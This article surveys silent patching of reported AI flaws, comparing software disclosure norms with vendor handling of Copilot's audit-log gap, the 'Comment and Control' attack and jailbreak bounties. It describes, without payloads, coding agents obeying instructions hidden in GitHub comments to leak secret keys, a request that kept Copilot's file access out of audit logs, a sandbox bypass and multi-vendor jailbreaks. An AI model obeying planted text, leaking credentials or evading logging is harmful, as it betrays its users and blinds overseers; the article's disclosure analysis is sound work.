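# Silent patching of reported AI model flaws and jailbreaks

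## What silent patching is, and what software security expects instead

Silent patching is the practice of fixing a flaw in software or an AI system without public notice. In a typical AI case, an outsider finds a way past a system's safeguards. This may be a jailbreak, an input technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, or a prompt injection, which hides instructions in material the system reads so that the system follows them as if they came from its user. The finder reports it to the vendor, the company behind the system, and some weeks later the technique stops working. The vendor has evidently changed something, but it publishes nothing, and the finder may never hear back.

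That silence can involve any of four omissions. The vendor may not answer or credit the finder. It may not tell users, some of whom relied on the system while the flaw was open and might want to check for damage. It may publish no record, so nobody can look the flaw up later or count how often such things happen. And it may not warn other vendors whose systems share the problem. A vendor can make some of these omissions without the others. For example, it can thank and pay a finder through a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports) but publish nothing, or it can publish a notice that leaves out the finder's name. A complaint that a vendor "patched it silently" is therefore incomplete unless it says who was not told.

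### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The usual standard is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which software security has developed over about thirty years. The finder reports the flaw privately, the vendor gets time to fix it, and the two then publish an agreed account. In practice the process has more steps, which serve different people.

The private report lets the vendor start work on the flaw before attackers learn of it. It also protects the finder. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) points out that going through the proper channel shows good faith and helps avoid legal conflict. The vendor then triages the report by checking that the problem is real and deciding how urgent it is.

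The next step is the embargo, an agreed period in which the finding stays private while the vendor prepares a fix. TechTarget's reference article *vulnerability disclosure* gives 90 days as the customary deadline, which most vendors accept, and Google has used it since 2015 for Project Zero, its team of vulnerability hunters. The deadline protects the public because the flaw will be published even if the vendor does nothing. According to Cattell and colleagues, the researchers who found the "divergence attack", which made ChatGPT reveal pieces of its training data, followed the same deadline with OpenAI, reporting the flaw privately and publishing only after the 90 days were up.

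Developers are expected to stay silent about a flaw during the embargo. Anyone, including attackers, can read a code change in an open-source project once it is public, so disclosure guidelines advise developers not to hint in the commit message that the change is security-related, as *Fixseeker* (2025) explains. They should disclose the flaw once users can install the fix.

The first step in ending the silence is to give the flaw an identifier in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of numbered vulnerabilities run by the American non-profit MITRE. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds a severity score and standard names for the affected products. This step mostly serves automated tools. A company with thousands of installed programs cannot follow the news about each of them, so it uses a scanner that checks installed products and versions against the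 CVE records, and the scanner misses any flaw without a record. Sun, Xing and colleagues (2023) point out in *Silent Vulnerable Dependency Alert Prediction with Vulnerability Key Aspect Explanation* that Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes updates to the components a project depends on, has no information about a flaw to pass on until someone enters it in GitHub's own database.

The advisory is a public notice, written for people, of which versions have the flaw and what to do about it. OpenSSL (2026), the project behind a widely used encryption library, published one on 9 June that meets every part of the norm. It includes a CVE number, a severity rating (moderate), a short title for the bug, the names and affiliations of three finders, and the name of the developer who wrote the fix. Being named may be an unpaid finder's only reward.

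Other vendors also use advisories to check their own code. When OpenSSL disclosed an overflow bug in December 2019, the maintainers of BoringSSL, Google's fork of OpenSSL, reviewed their code and reported in *OpenSSL Advisory* (2019) that they had removed the affected part in 2016. Without OpenSSL's advisory, they would have had nothing to check against.

When many companies build the same flawed component into their products, someone has to tell them about the flaw. In software that is often CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how a case proceeds after a finder asks for help. Analysts try to verify the report, decide whether to take the case and contact the vendor. If the vendor replies, they help it develop and test a patch where necessary, and help notify the "downstream" vendors that use the component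 in their own products. If it does not reply, they try to alert the downstream vendors themselves and then publish. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication at 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists, though the date can change in cases such as active exploitation. A vendor therefore cannot keep a flaw quiet by failing to reply once CERT/CC has taken the case. CERT/CC credits the finder unless he or she declines.

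### How well software keeps to its own norm

Software projects do not meet this standard very well, and the size of the shortfall matters when AI companies are held to the same standard. Sun and colleagues say that open-source maintainers fix more than half of their vulnerabilities silently, and credit the figure to a 2020 study by Wang and colleagues. As Sun and colleagues word it, that count includes vulnerabilities that reached the public databases after severe delays. Wang and colleagues also examined only three encryption libraries. *Detecting "0-Day" vulnerability*, a conference paper from the same project, reports twelve secret patches in those libraries. This is good evidence that secret patches exist in important software, but it doesn't reliably show what share of open-source fixes are secret.

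A better-founded number comes from *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which covers 832 CVEs in Maven, an ecosystem of mostly Java libraries. The study classes 361 of the fixes (43.4%) as silent, meaning that the fix carried no link to public information about the vulnerability. But every vulnerability in the sample had a CVE, so the study measures temporary silence, the kind that the guidelines recommend, and excludes fixes that nobody ever recorded.

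Public notice seems to influence people less than the norm assumes, at least among users of Java libraries. Hasan and colleagues observed 1,677 cases of a dependent project moving to the fixed version, and 85.3% of these came after the NVD entry. But in a sample of updates that had a linked discussion, only 7% of the discussions mentioned the vulnerability. Most of the updates were routine. The median delay from release to adoption was 10.4 days where projects had set Dependabot to propose new versions automatically, compared with 110.6 days without Dependabot.

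Users may delay installing an update if they aren't told that it fixes a vulnerability. Sun and colleagues give the example of a flaw in Apache Tomcat, a web server, whose maintainers committed a fix on 6 May 2020. Six days later, Dependabot proposed the new version to a project that used Tomcat. The proposal didn't mention a vulnerability, and the project rejected it. The project took the update on 27 July, 82 days after the fix, though the CVE had been public for 68 of those days.

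Silent patching is worse when the developers never disclose the flaw themselves. *Security impact ratings considered harmful* (2009) describes a fix to the Linux kernel that went more than ten months with no CVE and no mention of any security consequence, although attackers could exploit the bug. Vendors that package Linux for users decide which fixes to distribute partly by their expected security impact, so this one was not widely distributed. Fedora 7, one of those packages, never received it and stayed vulnerable until its support ended in June 2008. The bug got its CVE only in 2009, after the researchers had reported its security impact. This is probably not an isolated case. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading kernel maintainer, has argued that only a small fraction of the kernel's security fixes ever get a CVE, and that those fixes are in the code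 for an average of 100 days before they get one.

These data also show that the four omissions can occur separately. About a quarter of the open-source advisories in *Open or Sneaky?* (2021) had no CVE, so a person could read them but a scanner that relies on CVE records would miss them. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (2025) looked at 250 bounty reports that had not led to a CVE. In 70% of them, nobody gave a reason. In 13%, someone had asked for an identifier and heard nothing back. In 20%, the maintainers replied that a fix already existed, although a fix does not remove the need for an identifier.

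*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues for the finding that disclosure by third parties "greatly accelerated" the release of patches. This is probably the best empirical argument for the norm as a whole, but it bears less directly on silent patching because it concerns flaws that the vendor has yet to fix. After a silent fix, disclosure can only speed up how others respond to the flaw.

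### How AI flaws differ from bugs in code

A software vulnerability is usually an error in particular lines of code. The vendor corrects those lines, and anyone with both versions can confirm that the new one fixes the error. A model's behaviour is statistical, and everyone expects some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a report of one missed message is nearly worthless but a method for getting past the filter is useful. Other outputs are so bad that even one is unacceptable. There is little agreement on how to judge reports that fall between these extremes. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which summarises a workshop of security and machine-learning experts, describes deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. For example, wearing sunglasses can defeat face recognition,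 but it is hard to call that an attack.

Fixing a model also differs from patching software. A vendor may retrain the model, which can be expensive and, as Musser and colleagues note, can make it worse at ordinary tasks. Or the vendor may instead add a filter that catches the reported input. *Securing AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that patches for machine-learning systems often fix a flaw only partly, and it concludes that disclosures should do more to inform users as well as vendors. Partial fixes make the first omission more serious than it is in software, because a finder who gets no answer and sees the jailbreak fail cannot tell whether the vendor has removed the weakness or blocked one phrasing of it.

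Most consumer models run on the vendor's own servers, so the vendor can change them without users doing anything. That removes the most practical reason for an advisory, which is to get people to install something. It also removes the evidence, because users see no version number and nobody outside can reproduce the flaw after the change, as Cattell and colleagues observe. They add that CVEs for hosted services are rare. Researchers could study silent fixes in open-source code because the code's history is public, and a quiet fix can be found there years later. A hosted model has no public history, so outsiders mostly learn of a silent patch when the person who found the flaw talks about it, and nobody can work out a percentage like the one for Maven.

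*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that AI failures, like software vulnerabilities, may transfer between models and systems. A filter on one company's servers protects only that company's users, so other vendors' users may still be exposed to the same flaw.

Cattell and colleagues concluded that the existing process could not cover all this. As of 2024, they could cite two machine-learning entries that MITRE recognised in the CVE catalogue. In a third case, a bypass of the security firm Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC had published a notice but there was no CVE. They proposed a parallel system, coordinated flaw disclosure, for any unexpected behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of a model's design. The vendor would set out intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it is known to fail, and each report would be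 judged against that card. The finder would submit sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have given. If the vendor rejected the report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at the vendor's confidential data. The system would keep accepted samples and rerun them on later versions, because flaws that disappear can return.

This design is aimed mainly at a vendor that is the only party able to verify a flaw and also judges whether it counts. Cattell and colleagues mention quiet fixes once, near the end of the paper, where they acknowledge that a vendor may reject a report without engaging with it and then address the problem without saying so. That passage is about vulnerability disclosure in general, and they call such cases limited. An obvious weakness of the proposal is that the vendor writes the card and could write it narrowly. To address this,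 they include a "common use" clause, which widens the scope once enough people use a model in a way the card does not cover.

Ghosh also co-wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) with Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, which extended the argument to general-purpose AI. *FLARE-AI* cites it for the judgement that AI flaw reporting is neither streamlined nor interoperable, and as one source of a broader definition of a flaw: conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy, explicit or implicit, on the safety, security or other unwanted effects of an AI system. The wording closely follows CERT/CC's definition of a software vulnerability, which covers only security policies. Because a policy can be implicit, the definition also depends less on the vendor's own card. A jailbreak is a flaw in this sense even if the vendor's bounty rules exclude it. The emphasis has also moved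 from who judges a report to where it goes afterwards. The *FLARE-AI* survey of twelve reporting systems found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

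## Case reports of AI flaws fixed without public notice

Two finders have published accounts with enough dates and vendor replies to check for the four omissions. One account concerns Microsoft, and the other concerns Anthropic, Google and GitHub.

### Missing entries in the Copilot audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that reads and summarises a company's files. Whenever it opens a file for an employee, an entry should appear in the company's audit log, which shows who has read what. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training firm Pistachio, found that a simple request to Copilot could keep the entry out of the log. He reported this to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles outside reports, and later described the exchange in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*.

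According to its guide for finders, MSRC first reproduces a flaw and then develops a fix. Korman's case moved to "reproducing" on 7 July. Three days later he went back to gather more evidence and found that Copilot already behaved differently, though the case's status had not changed. He worried that MSRC would now tell him it could not reproduce the flaw. When he asked about the change, MSRC moved the status to "develop" without explanation. On 2 August it told him the full fix would come on 17 August and he could publish from 18 August.

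Microsoft thus took 44 days to fix the flaw, about half the customary 90. Korman and Microsoft disagreed over public notice. Korman asked when he would get a CVE number, and MSRC replied that it assigns them only when customers must act to stay protected, whereas this fix would reach Copilot automatically. Korman answered with a link to Microsoft's policy. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) had introduced CVEs for cloud services, and heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft had promised them for critical flaws even when customers need not act. MSRC then gave a second reason, telling Korman for the first time that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical".

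The second reason does fit the policy, as Korman concedes in a footnote, but he objects to the policy itself. He thinks Microsoft should look at each flaw and issue a CVE whenever someone outside the company needs to assess the risk. On a call on 14 August, Microsoft told him it did not plan to inform customers in any other way.

Korman's argument is persuasive for this flaw because the fix only corrected future logs. Suppose a company suspects that an employee who left in June 2025 took confidential files. It searches the log, finds no entry and may wrongly conclude that the employee never read them. Korman also mentions lawsuits that use audit logs as evidence, and organisations that rely on them to comply with HIPAA, the American law on health data. None of these customers had to install anything, but they needed to know that a missing log entry from before 18 August was weak evidence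 that a file had not been read.

The number of incorrect logs is much less certain. Korman found the problem by accident while testing a feature for Pistachio, and he infers that most organisations with Copilot probably have gaps in their logs. He could not show a screenshot of an accidental case because Copilot had removed the old chat from its history. Microsoft could have settled the question with its own data, but he says it never disputed his view of how widespread the problem was.

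Korman later learned that he was not the first to find the flaw. Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had described it in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online. Anyone at the talk could have used the trick for the following year, so Microsoft's silence in 2025 kept little from attackers and mainly affected customers who had missed the talk.

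Microsoft did not tell users and published no record, so two of the four omissions clearly apply here. It answered Korman, though grudgingly, and let him publish. The flaw was in Microsoft's own logging, and nobody has shown that other vendors shared it, so there was probably no one else to warn. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry* now provides a public record of the case, with a number and a description, but it relies on Korman's account.

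In August 2025, the monitoring company Datadog found a similar flaw in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Certain changes to an agent's settings left no log entry (Knowles, 2026). Microsoft also rated this flaw "important", and had restored the entries by 5 October. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) lists other records that a security team can search to see who used the tool while the entries were missing. A notice with the same kind of advice could have helped Copilot customers in the summer of 2025. Datadog kept testing after the fix and found in November that two of the four repaired entry types were again failing to appear reliably. In March 2026, MSRC said its engineers could not reproduce this.

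### Comment and Control

The second case involves coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks) on GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store code and discuss changes to it. An outsider can trick an agent into publishing a project's secret keys by writing instructions in a proposed change or a comment that the agent reads. On 15 April, security researcher Aonan Guan showed in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) that the same attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. Guan found the flaw in Anthropic's product, then tested the other two with researchers from Johns Hopkins University.

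Guan reported the Anthropic flaw in October 2025 through the bug bounty platform HackerOne. Lyons (2026) writes in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal credentials, and Guan demonstrated that it could. In November, Anthropic paid him $100 and raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, which counts as critical. It also blocked one command from his demonstration and added a warning to the documentation that the tool should be used only on changes from trusted contributors.

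Google paid $1,337. Guan states the amount in his own post, and Lyons and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* repeat it, although The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* calls it undisclosed. Google credited Guan and four other researchers by name. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan sent evidence from the product's own code that GitHub had tried to prevent this kind of theft. In March 2026, GitHub paid $500 and described the problem as an architectural limitation.

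All three vendors answered the finders and paid them, but when Guan published, none had issued a CVE or an advisory. Guan told Lyons he knew that some users had pinned their projects to a vulnerable version, which stopped automatic updates. Without an advisory, those users had no particular reason to change the setting. This problem applies to the Anthropic and Google tools but not to the Copilot agent, which GitHub runs on its own servers. However, Guan advises Copilot users to check tasks they have already given the agent for hidden instructions.

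Anthropic's warning counts as partial notice, because anyone who read the updated documentation would have learned how to use the tool more safely. But the passage that Lyons quotes mentions neither a demonstrated theft nor an affected version, and people who had already installed the tool were unlikely to reread the instructions. VentureBeat's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* gives more of the vendor's side: Anthropic intended the tool for trusted material, so users who opened it to strangers accepted extra risk. GitHub's default settings also withhold secrets from changes that outsiders propose, which limits how many projects were exposed. This is a reasonable account of who should have configured what, but it is harder to reconcile with a critical rating. It also relies heavily on the vendor's own description of intended use, which is the weak point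 in the proposal by Cattell and colleagues.

The published accounts also don't describe any of the three vendors warning another. The researchers took the attack from one company to the next themselves. Guan expects it to work on other agents that read outside material and have access to secrets, including assistants for email and workplace chat. Microsoft has written that the security pattern is consistent across vendors' tools of this kind, so the shared risk is known within the industry.

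It is less clear whether the companies actually patched the flaws. VentureBeat reports that all three patched quietly, yet GitHub told Guan only that it was exploring further restrictions. Google added instructions to its agent's prompt, but Guan told SecurityWeek that the agent's powers stayed the same. He also said that the attack on Anthropic's tool should still work in principle with a different payload, though he had not attempted a full bypass after the fix. If he is right, users needed a notice more than they would have after a complete repair, because only they could remove the agent's access to secrets.

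### A case in which the vendor replied

Guan complained again in 2026, and this time Anthropic responded publicly. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that he found a way around the network sandbox in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The sandbox is supposed to block connections to sites the user has not approved. Guan reported the flaw on 3 April, and Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate. He then objected that the company had fixed the flaw without a CVE or a mention in its release notes.

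Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team had found the flaw first. It said the fix had appeared in a public code repository on 27 March and reached users on 31 March, three days before Guan's report. If those dates are right, Anthropic owed him no credit for the discovery. But users got no notice, so anyone who had relied on the sandbox since its release in October 2025 would have had to find the code change and work out what it meant.

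An earlier flaw in the same sandbox did get a CVE. Until an update on 26 November 2025, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it. The CVE named a component called sandbox-runtime rather than Claude Code. Guan argues that most Claude Code users do not know the component exists, so would not have realised the notice applied to them.

### AI flaws that vendors did publish

Vendors do publish some AI flaws, including ones that need no action from users. On 18 August 2026 Microsoft issued CVE-2026-24301 for an information disclosure flaw in the web version of Copilot. It had already fully mitigated the flaw, and said in the advisory that the purpose of the CVE was "further transparency". Microsoft credited three finders, one of them its own employee. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* lists another Copilot flaw,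 found by the security company Varonis, as CVE-2026-42824.

The August advisory undercuts the first reason MSRC gave Korman, since Microsoft evidently can issue a CVE for a hosted product when customers have nothing to install. It is consistent with the second reason, because Microsoft rated this flaw critical. Publication therefore depended on a severity rating that Microsoft itself assigned. In Korman's case, that rating did not reflect whether customers could trust their old records, which was what they most needed to know.

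Anthropic has also publicly disclosed flaws in Claude Code. The GitLab Advisory Database's *Claude Code has a Path Restriction Bypass via ZSH Clobber* (2026) reproduces a February notice about a flaw that let the agent write files outside its permitted folder. Most users had already received the fix through automatic updates, but Anthropic still issued the notice and thanked the finder. In June, the CVE Program's *Claude Code* (2026) recorded a medium-severity flaw that could let an attacker extract data through a pre-approved website. It lists the affected and fixed versions. Anthropic thus had a process for disclosing a medium-severity flaw in one product, but the critical flaw in its security-review tool had no CVE or advisory when Guan published.

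Google's record is similar. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026) dates an advisory for Google's coding agent to 24 April, nine days after Guan's post, and the corresponding CVE followed on 24 June. Both cover a different flaw from Guan's, one that involves a malicious settings file. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) gives this flaw the maximum severity of 10, credits two finders and lists the same GitHub tool that Guan had attacked. Neither this record nor the June record for Claude Code supplies the missing notice for Comment and Control.

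The type of flaw may explain part of the difference. VentureBeat stated in April that no one had yet issued a CVE for prompt injection in a coding agent. This is true only on a narrow reading, because an attacker exploiting the February flaw in Claude Code, which did receive a CVE, also had to get untrusted text in front of the agent. That CVE describes the faulty check on where the agent could write, which Anthropic could correct in code and tie to a version number. In Comment and Control, the agent obeyed text that it had to read to do its job. A vendor can reduce that risk but may have no version it can honestly list as fixed. This makes such fixes hard to catalogue, but it would not have prevented a plain advisory.

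### Jailbreaks

The best-documented jailbreak fixes are those in which CERT/CC took part and published the notice itself. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) covers "Time Bandit", a jailbreak that confused ChatGPT about the historical period under discussion. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on 16 December 2024 and published on 30 January 2025, 45 days later, as its policy provides. The note credits the finder, Dave Kuszmar, and reports that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw. It also quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, who thanked Kuszmar and spoke generally about the company's safety efforts. Neither the note nor the spokesperson's statement explains what OpenAI changed or when.

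Three months later CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' models with almost identical wording. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT/CC, 2025) lists eight affected services for one of them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and seven for the other. CERT/CC contacted most of the vendors on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, before publishing on 25 April. The accounts of Comment and Control describe no such warning to other vendors.

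The vendors disclosed very little. The note reports that various affected vendors had made statements and altered their services to prevent the jailbreak, but the only vendor statement it includes is from DeepSeek, which called the finding a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural vulnerability. According to the note, CERT/CC received no statement from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or X. Readers therefore cannot tell which companies changed their services or whether a given service is still exposed. These changes may well be silent patches by individual vendors within a publicly disclosed case. They are weaker evidence than Korman's account, because nobody has published a dated exchange in which a vendor received the jailbreak, fixed it and declined to tell anyone.

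### What case reports can support

A single well-documented case is enough to show that a vendor has fixed a reported AI flaw and chosen not to tell its customers. Korman's account comes close to that standard because he quotes Microsoft's replies and dates each step. However, one case cannot show how often this happens. A silent patch becomes known only if someone outside the company notices the change and writes about it, and nobody knows how many finders did neither. CVE counts also omit silent patches.

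The accounts also come mostly from the researchers who found the flaws, and two of the three main complaints come from Guan alone. Microsoft's position in the audit-log case is known mainly from Korman's quotations, and none of the three vendors in Comment and Control answered Lyons's questions. In the sandbox dispute, Anthropic's reply changed the story about credit, though not the complaint about users, which is a reason to be cautious about one-sided accounts. Press coverage adds less confirmation than the number of articles suggests, because most of them draw on the same finder's post or an interview with him.

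The detailed cases involve flaws in products that handle files, keys and network connections. The lack of notice mattered to customers because they needed to distrust old logs, replace credentials or change settings. A jailbreak that extracts forbidden instructions from a chatbot usually leaves other customers with nothing comparable to check. Information about the jailbreak is most useful to other vendors and researchers who want to know whether the same technique works elsewhere, and the CERT/CC notes are the only evidence here that anyone told them.

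## What vendor policies, reporting forms and confidentiality terms show

Many AI vendors publish their rules for flaw reports, so researchers can compare far more companies than the case reports cover. The rules show which flaws a vendor agrees to look at and what the finder may reveal afterwards, but not what the vendor fixed or whom it told.

### Which flaws vendors accept

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They chose vendors from the market-research firm Gartner's product lists because many companies advertise AI that plays little part in their products. For each vendor, they searched the main bounty platforms, a database of security.txt files (in which websites state how to report flaws) and the open web, then checked the company's own site. They found no reporting channel of any kind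 for 96 vendors (36%). They acknowledge that they may have missed some, but someone with a flaw to report would probably have missed them too. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel.

The other 168 vendors had at least a contact address. Only 48 of the 264 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each one by theme, such as an accepted flaw or a reason for excluding one. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). One of them then labelled the rest.

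Vendors most readily accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems. All nine mentions of unauthorised access to data put it in scope, as do ten of the 14 mentions of prompt injection. Only three of the 11 policies that mention jailbreaks accept reports of them, and only one of the seven mentions of hallucination puts it in scope. The jailbreak figure covers 11 vendors, so it can't support a claim about the whole industry. Most of the other vendors' policies don't make clear whether a jailbreak report would be welcome.

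Vendors give several reasons for excluding AI flaws. Eight say the flaws have too little demonstrable impact, seven that the "attack" is expected model behaviour, five that the results can't be reproduced consistently, and four that the risk is low. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and full mitigation may be infeasible. OpenAI argues that model safety problems "cannot be fixed directly". That may be true of a complete fix, but OpenAI did mitigate the Time Bandit jailbreak after CERT/CC reported it, and vendors can make partial fixes silently too.

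Piao and colleagues call 115 of the vendors "silent", meaning that their policies do not mention AI, not that they patch flaws silently. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, is in this group, yet it has published an advisory about a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent. Microsoft is among the nine vendors that the study classes as most supportive of AI reports, yet it declined to tell customers about the gaps in Copilot's audit log. Two examples don't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to infer a vendor's conduct from its policy.

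Piao and colleagues report in a table that 56% of the policies that mention AI flaws have a section of guidelines on disclosure, compared with 50% of the others. They do not report what these sections permit.

### Where excluded jailbreak reports go

Piao and colleagues found eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, that exclude AI flaws from their bounties but accept reports of them through a separate form, email address or team. They pay nothing for these reports.

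Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe their experience of these channels in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, finds and reports jailbreaks himself. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Both have a stake in the matter because the channels they argue for would pay and credit researchers like them, though Gleave also works with the companies he criticises.

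A test of the reporting tools inside Google's products found that a user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but receives no acknowledgement. A user can also report unlawful content, though Google warns that this does not guarantee any action. Neither tool has a place to describe the jailbreak method. If Google later blocked the method, the finder could not tell whether the report had helped.

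SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, takes reports about its models' behaviour by email. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the company to report a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. He included screenshots of the model's answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply. His is the only account, and he doesn't say whether the jailbreak later stopped working. If his account is accurate, the company failed to answer a very serious report, but it may have fixed the flaw quietly or done nothing.

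Anthropic's security bounty policy of May 2026 excludes jailbreaks but gives an email address for reporting them, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounty programmes has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving chemical or biological weapons. It is less clear what response the researcher can expect. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days and to credit the finder in any public notice, but nothing in the policy extends those promises to jailbreaks.

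### What the reporting forms provide for

Longpre and colleagues' *FLARE-AI* survey found little evidence that developers publish reports or share them with competitors. It also recorded what 12 reporting systems formally allow. Four belong to AI developers (one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI), and the rest belong to coordinators such as CERT/CC, incident databases and similar bodies. Three of the 12 let the finder stay anonymous, nine have a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for coordinating with other organisations.

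The security forms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have both a disclosure route and a sharing process. But Longpre and colleagues recorded only whether a process existed, not how often anyone used it. The forms also matter less for jailbreaks than one would expect from the totals, because the three forms with these provisions are for security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's form for reporting harmful content, which is the more obvious place to report a jailbreak that has made ChatGPT produce something forbidden, has neither provision.

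The finding of "little evidence" of sharing in practice is weaker evidence than the counts, because an outsider would see the same thing whether developers shared nothing or shared reports privately. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one possible private route, an information-sharing agreement brokered by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for public disclosure of how much it is used.

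Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including nine who worked for AI developers and 14 academics. The aim was to improve a reporting tool that the team was building, so this was not a representative survey. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even fewer knew of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Researchers repeatedly asked the team where to report a flaw that affected several developers. They usually had to complete several forms, each asking for different information. If a finder gives up after the first form, that developer decides whether anyone warns the others.

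### Confidentiality in jailbreak bounties

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects, but only if the finder agrees to keep them confidential. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biological-safety questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) later doubled the reward and limited testing after 27 July to the newer GPT-5.6. Participants need an invitation or a successful application, and the confidentiality agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI (2025) used the same clause for a similar bounty in July 2025, so it appears to be the company's standard term.

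Anthropic's agreement goes further by explicitly restricting disclosure after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a clause that forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without Anthropic's express consent, whereas an ordinary embargo would end with the fix. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a separate critique of such schemes, describes Anthropic's programme as open only to accepted or invited researchers who sign a confidentiality agreement, with rewards of up to $35,000.

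Outsiders usually learn of a silent patch from the people who reported the flaw, and these terms bar them from discussing it. A participant in these bounties may receive a reply and a large payment but cannot reveal that the flaw existed or that the vendor fixed it. This may be partly why nobody has published a dated account of a silently patched jailbreak, though there may also be few such cases to report.

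The agreements may also stop warnings from reaching other vendors. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unclear whether a participant who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may report it to the other companies. A participant barred from doing so could not report one attack to three vendors, as the Comment and Control researchers did.

Some fixes made under these agreements would not be silent patches in the usual sense. The bounty described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, from May 2025, covered safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block harmful ones. Anthropic had not yet deployed these classifiers, so no customer had relied on them and Anthropic had nobody to notify about flaws it fixed before release. OpenAI's 2026 bounty, by contrast, covered a model already in use.

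Even an open programme can leave little public record. OpenAI has another bounty, mostly for reports of agents that cause material harm, for instance after a prompt injection. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* counts only six rewarded reports since July 2025 and notes that nobody outside OpenAI can see which reports it accepted or why. The low number might mean that OpenAI is hard to satisfy, but the paper considers robust systems the likelier explanation.

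### One company, different terms

Anthropic can look open in one comparison and closed in another because its reporting channels have different terms. Piao and colleagues place it in their most supportive group, and its security form has every provision for anonymity, disclosure and sharing that Longpre and colleagues looked for. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe indefinite secrecy under its bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks.

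| Channel | What it covers | Who can report | Can the finder publish? | Can the finder tell other vendors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic security bounty | Flaws in code and infrastructure, not jailbreaks | The public | Yes, after written confirmation from Anthropic | Yes, about similar flaws in their services |
| Anthropic weapons-related jailbreak bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted or invited researchers | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix | Unclear |
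| Anthropic cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | The public | Yes, once the two sides agree on timing | Yes |
| OpenAI biological jailbreak bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted or invited researchers | Confidentiality agreement covers all findings | Unclear |

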